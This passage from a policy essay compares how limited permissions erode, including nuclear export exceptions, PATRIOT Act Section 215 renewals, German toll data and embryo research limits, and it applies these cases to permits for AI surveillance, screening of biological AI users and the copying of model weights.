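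Nuclear exporters have made exceptions to their rules too. In 2008 the exporters, by then called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, agreed to let members conduct civilian nuclear trade with India, even though India had kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, India put more of its civilian reactors under inspection. The group works by consensus, so a single member could have blocked the decision, and several hesitated before the United States persuaded them.

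Inspections can also miss work that a country doesn't declare. Iraq belonged to the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site to check the material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been secretly working on a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same site. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to sign it.

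When inspectors find a breach, somebody still has to act on it. In 1992 their samples from North Korea contradicted the government's account of how much plutonium it had made. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### An end date: the USA PATRIOT Act

The US Congress passed the PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. Many members felt they had barely had time to read it, so Congress added a sunset clause under which 16 of the surveillance provisions would expire on 31 December 2005 unless it voted to keep them.

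| Deadline | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Passed two short extensions, then made 14 provisions permanent and extended the other two to the end of 2009 |
| 31 December 2009 | Extended the two by two months, then by a year |
| 28 February 2011 | Extended them by three months, then by four years |
| 1 June 2015 | Let them lapse, then restored them the next day with new restrictions |
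| 15 December 2019 | Extended them by three months |
| 15 March 2020 | Let them lapse |

Most of the temporary powers therefore became permanent at the first serious review. One of the other two was Section 215, which let the FBI demand business records. It came up for renewal ten times, counting the short extensions. Congress renewed it on time eight times and a day late in June 2015, then let it expire in March 2020.

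The reviews also missed the most important change. In May 2006, two months after Congress renewed Section 215, a secret court accepted that the government could use it to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans who weren't suspected of anything. Congress renewed the power four more times before Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. Some members of Congress knew about it, but the public didn't, and there was little open debate about what Section 215 now allowed.

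After the bulk collection became public, a government watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Section 215 was due to expire in June 2015, and its supporters needed a new law to keep it, which gave critics the bargaining power to end the bulk collection.

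The final lapse was partly an accident. In 2020 each house voted to renew the powers in some form, but the two never agreed on one version, and President Trump threatened a veto. Without a sunset clause, the same deadlock would have left the powers in force. Even after the lapse, the FBI could keep using them in investigations that had begun before the deadline.

Britain's experience was similar. Parliament passed emergency terrorism powers in 1974 that were due to expire after six months, kept renewing or replacing them for a quarter of a century, and then passed a permanent law in 2000. France has twice extended the end date of its AI surveillance trial. The German toll exception is different because it was due to end when new tachographs arrived, which would give inspectors something better than the toll data they were losing. Nobody was offering the FBI a replacement for Section 215.

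### Screening the users of biological models

Developers of biological AI can keep a model on their own computers and decide who may use it. They might ask users for a name, an institution and a research purpose, refuse certain requests, and log the rest. The paper on the drug-design experiment recommends something similar.

AlphaFold 3 shows how quickly a developer can loosen such a limit. When Google DeepMind announced the model in May 2024, outsiders could use it only through a website. Hundreds of scientists complained that they couldn't check or build on the work. In November the company released the code and began giving the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to academics who applied. It made both decisions, to restrict access and then to widen it, without any government taking part.

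In the same month, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a model with similar accuracy that anyone, including companies, can download and use. DeepMind can still turn down an applicant, but the applicant can get a comparable tool elsewhere in a few minutes. However, much of the argument over AlphaFold 3 concerned commercial use and scientific openness, and predicting a protein's structure is a long way from making a weapon.

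Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a more dangerous model, and five of them want to do harm. A good screening process turns away four of the five, along with 200 honest researchers who can't prove where they work. That tradeoff might be worthwhile. But if an equally capable model is free to download, the four use that one instead, and the screening stops only honest researchers who follow the rules.

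Only about 3% of the biological tools surveyed for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had any safeguards, so most developers of these tools don't screen users. Where screening exists, the developer usually designs it and can relax it without anyone else's approval. A rejected applicant can try another company unless developers share the names of people they refuse. An approved user can also share a password or let an AI agent run the tool on someone else's behalf.

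Screening works better when a dangerous project needs help from several places. An attacker who has designed something on a computer may still have to order DNA, and a supplier can check both the customer and the sequence. Leaving dangerous data out of training can also help, although later training can partly undo the effect. A developer who relies only on a check at the point of download is relying on the step that is easiest to avoid.

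### Comparing the five

| Case | Who gains from widening? | Is the line easy to see? | Can outsiders detect a breach? | Does widening need a new public decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German toll data | Police and some hauliers | Yes | Often, if the data become evidence in court | Yes, an act of parliament |
| Embryo research | Researchers and perhaps future patients | Yes, anyone can count the days | Yes, from laboratory records | Yes, an act of parliament |
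| Peaceful nuclear supply | Governments that want a weapon | Not in 1956, and much more so after 1978 | Usually at declared sites, but less often at secret ones | Not for India in 1974, but exporters must now agree to exceptions |
| Section 215 | Agencies already using the power | The end date was clear, but the scope wasn't | No, until someone leaked it | Yes for renewal, no for a secret reinterpretation |
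| Biological models | Developers and users | Rarely | Partly on a server, hardly at all after a download | Usually no |

The two limits that have held best, on toll data and embryos, are clearly drawn, and only an act of parliament can widen them. Section 215 also needed repeated votes, but the agencies that benefited from it could describe threats that legislators could not check. A required vote seems to help most when the people voting know how officials are using the permission.

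Five cases can't show how often limits hold. People remember India's test because it was a spectacular failure, and privacy campaigners remember the toll law because it is a rare success. Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database, also began with a narrow purpose, but the EU later widened it. Section 215's ten deadlines don't give a rate either, since they concern one power and many of the same politicians voted each time. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to start, before looking at any results, by listing every limited permission that a legislature granted in some period, and then follow all of them. The list would include many dull limits that nobody tried to change.

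We also can't fully separate the effect of the devices meant to keep a permission narrow from the effect of the circumstances in these cases. For example, the toll ban might not have lasted if the police had had no other way to find a lorry.

### Which conditions can an AI permission meet?

The easiest condition to write into a permit is that any new use requires a new decision. The city could allow the stadium software to send alerts only about unattended bags, so the council would have to vote before it could send loitering alerts. The permit should cover a particular version of the software, because otherwise an update could add the new function before the council votes. It should also say that no general police power overrides it, since that was the gap the Gummersbach court found.

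A constitutional rule would be harder to change than a permit. Germany's Constitutional Court requires the state to define precisely what it will do with personal data that people must hand over, which gave the toll ban a stronger legal basis. But Volokh warns that a strong right can start its own slippery slope. A court that began by protecting people from face recognition might eventually forbid the bag detector too.

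Some AI systems can be restricted by a visible line. For example, anyone can check whether an alert contains a name. A limit on training compute can also be set as a number, but a fixed limit would permit more capable systems every year as training methods improve. The 14-day limit on embryo research doesn't have this problem, because embryos reach the same stage by day 14 as they did in 1990. Legislators would have to vote to lower the compute limit just to keep it equally strict, and a deadlock like the one that ended Section 215 would let it keep loosening.

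Detection depends on who keeps the records. If the stadium's supplier sent a log of every search and alert to the data-protection authority, an official could notice that someone had started looking for people. If the club kept the only copy, the authority would have to rely on a leak, as Congress and the public did. Inspectors would also need the right to visit unannounced and to examine systems the club hadn't declared, which inspectors in Iraq lacked.

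The remaining condition is the hardest to meet, because a city can't stop the police or the supplier from benefiting if the permission grows. But it can make the narrow version easier to live with, as the tachograph did for the German freight office. For example, a city might pay for more officers on match days so that the police need the cameras less. It can also set an end date and state in advance what result would justify renewal, which the French parliament didn't do.

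### When the weights can be copied

All of this assumes that the system stays within the authorities' reach. Toll Collect runs one system under German law, and an embryo is in a particular dish. An AI model on its developer's server is similarly within reach. The developer can refuse a request, an inspector can read the logs, and someone can switch the model off when the permission ends.

The accounting that inspectors use to detect missing plutonium would not detect the copying of a model's weights. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a plant's stock 8 kg short of its records, but copying weights leaves the original in place. Copies are also easy to carry. The small open version of ESM3, which anyone can download, has 1.4 billion parameters, so at two bytes each, its weights take up about 2.8 gigabytes, less than many films. The largest version would take up about 197 gigabytes and fit on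 an ordinary portable drive.

Copying undermines the other devices too. A licence can restrict a model to medical research, but the developer can't see what people do with it on their own computers. A sunset clause can make it illegal to use the model after 2028, but it doesn't delete the copies people already have. Screening applies only to the first recipient, who can then give copies to anyone.

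The nuclear comparison works for training the largest models, which takes thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and buildings that inspectors can visit. It works much less well for running a small model that someone else has already trained. An official who is unsure about such a model can permit it only on a server at first and allow downloads later, but can't restrict it to a server once people have downloaded it.
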